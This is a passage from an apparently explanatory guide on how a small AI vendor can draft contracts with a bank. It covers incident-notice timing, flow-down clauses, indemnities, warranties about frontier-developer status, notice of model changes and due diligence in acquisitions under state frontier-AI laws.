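| New York and Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same circumstances | Critical safety incidents | Public authorities |
| Proposed clause for US federal contracts | 72 hours | Incidents affecting government data | The federal customer |
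| OpenAI's data processing addendum | "Without undue delay" | Security incidents affecting customers' personal data | The customer |

A's time limit should therefore run from when A learns of a problem. Suppose the upstream developer discovers a leak at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells A at 5 p.m. on Wednesday. If A has 24 hours from when it learned of the leak, it must tell the bank by 5 p.m. on Thursday, 80 hours after the developer's discovery. If the contract instead gave A 72 hours from the developer's discovery, A would have only 16 hours left. If the developer had waited another day, A would have been in breach before it learned of the leak.

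A can offer to report problems in its own product within 24 hours and to pass on the developer's notices within one business day. The bank may not like the gap, but to promise faster notice of the developer's problems, A would need information it doesn't have.

### Flow-down clauses

Some terms pass from the upstream developer through A to the bank. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow its usage policy and its policy on supported countries. Customers must also evaluate whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and answer reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. A can include the restrictions from both policies in its contract with the bank and cut off access if the bank ignores them.

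The developer's requests for information can conflict with the bank's terms. If the bank's confidentiality clause bars A from telling anyone how the bank uses the chatbot, A can't answer the developer without breaching the clause. The clause needs an exception for such requests.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, need the same attention. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend OpenAI's indemnity to claims that a customer's use of the model's output infringes intellectual property. Exceptions can depend on what the customer or its end users knew or should have known. If A gave the bank an indemnity without the same exceptions, A could lose its own protection because of a bank employee's conduct and still have to pay the bank. The service terms also override the customer's main agreement where the two conflict, so A has to check them whenever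 they change.

The bank proposes other terms. Shumaker advises buyers to make vendors certify compliance, supply transparency reports and audit summaries, and give notice of incidents within a fixed time. Those terms make sense in a contract with a frontier developer, but A can honour them only in part.

| What the bank asks for | What A can promise by itself | What depends on the upstream developer |
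|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Notice of problems A finds in its product | Problems inside the developer's systems; A can pass on notices it receives |
| No training on the bank's data | A won't train on it | Whether the developer does; A can quote the developer's terms |
| Audit rights | Access to A's records and test results | Access to the developer's systems; A can supply reports the developer shares |
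| Deletion at the end of the contract | Deletion of A's copies | Copies on the developer's servers |
| Certified compliance with the frontier laws | An accurate statement of A's own status | The developer's compliance; A can link to its public statements |

B's answers would be much the same, because the upstream developer holds the weights and runs the training. C controls most of the items in the last column, at least if it runs the model on its own machines. It can delete data, let an auditor examine the weights, and investigate an incident without asking anyone. The main thing it can't vouch for is the original training.

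Some flow-down clauses suit any supplier. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which OpenAI includes in its supplier contracts, require suppliers to run an information security programme and review it at least once a year, or sooner after a security incident or a material change in the law. A 40-person company can meet this requirement because it concerns only the company's own organisation.

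California has tried writing a flow-down clause into a statute. According to a California Assembly analysis, the AI Transparency Act originally made providers require their licensees, by contract, to keep a system's ability to embed hidden disclosures. Providers had to revoke the licence if they learned that a licensee had removed that ability. The September amendment replaced this with a notice process. A provider that knows a licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to notify the licensee or end its authorisation. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back to the provider. A downstream company that licenses an image or voice model needs someone to read these notices, because four days isn't long to repair a model.

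### Warranties about status

A buyer may ask a vendor to warrant that it isn't a frontier developer. Company A could sign that safely, but a warranty about facts would be better: "We have not trained, or started to train, any AI model, and we will tell you before we do." The bank can check this against A's records, and its truth doesn't depend on how a court interprets the definition of a frontier developer.

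The same choice matters much more for Company C. If C warranted that it wasn't a frontier developer and a court later ruled that the original developer's compute counted toward C's total, C would be in breach even if it had changed nothing. C can instead warrant its own compute figure for each released version, state where it got the original developer's figure, and promise to tell customers if either figure changes or if it starts a run that would take its own total past 10^26.

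The ordinary warranty that a supplier "complies with all applicable laws" is also a risk for C. If C turned out to be a frontier developer that had never published a transparency report, the main civil penalties wouldn't apply to it, but every customer with that warranty could claim a breach. Those customers might struggle to prove any loss, though some contracts would let them terminate anyway. C can avoid the problem by disclosing its uncertain status in an attachment to the warranty.

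Dates also need checking before they go into a warranty. Shumaker's table gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the transparency and incident reporting duties in Illinois, but these probably begin a year earlier. A small frontier developer that relied on the table might wrongly warrant in 2027 that it had no reporting duties.

### Notice of a change of model

A bank that has tested Company A's chatbot will want to know before A replaces the model behind it. A can promise 30 days' notice of a switch it chooses to make, but not of changes the upstream developer makes. Before a switch it chooses, A can also test the new model on the same questions.

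A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement lets OpenAI update its services periodically but requires it to notify customers if an update materially reduces functionality. Customers who want to terminate then have five business days to give notice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the five-day period was still in the version captured on 19 August 2026. If OpenAI notified A on a Monday, A would have until the following Monday to decide. A bank with a 30-day review period would then still have more than three weeks left to object, but A could no longer terminate under this clause.

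The OpenAI clause also doesn't cover every change that matters to a bank. An update that made the model more willing to discuss investments might not reduce its functionality, but the bank's compliance team would want to know about it. A's contract with the bank could therefore define a change of model as a different developer, a different version, new fine-tuning, or a major change to the instructions or filters. A would give 30 days' notice of its own changes and one business day's notice of changes that the developer announced to it. The bank would have the right to switch off the chatbot in either case.

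A can reduce the problem by using a fixed version of the model, where the developer offers one, instead of a name that always points to the newest release. Developers eventually retire fixed versions, so A should check the published retirement dates before signing a three-year contract.

### Acquisitions and investors

Shumaker also recommends that companies buying AI businesses add frontier-developer classification, framework readiness and exposure to enforcement to their due diligence. ZwillGen expects the laws to influence investors' due diligence too, even on companies the laws don't cover. The check takes one question for Company A, but its result could change the price of a deal for Company C.

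Suppose a software group with $3 billion in revenue plans to buy C. If C is a frontier developer, the group's revenue would put C in the upper tier when the deal closed. C would then need a frontier AI framework and, if it operated in New York, a disclosure statement. The group should have both documents ready before closing, or decide with its lawyers to rely on the narrower reading of the compute clause.

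The group should ask for C's coverage memorandum, the records that support it, and C's plans for future training. If C started a run of 2 × 10^26 operations between signing and closing, it would become a frontier developer under either reading. The purchase agreement can require the group's consent for such a run.

C's old questionnaires belong in the same review. If C told 200 customers that the frontier laws were "not applicable", and the group's lawyers conclude that C was probably covered, the group will own a company with 200 answers to correct. An indemnity from C's current owners could cover the cost of any claims.

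The group could buy C's weights and software without buying the company. It would then avoid most of C's past contracts, and buying a finished model doesn't by itself make the buyer a frontier developer. But if the group trained the model further, it would face C's original question of whether inherited compute counts. If it does, the group's revenue would put it in the upper tier.
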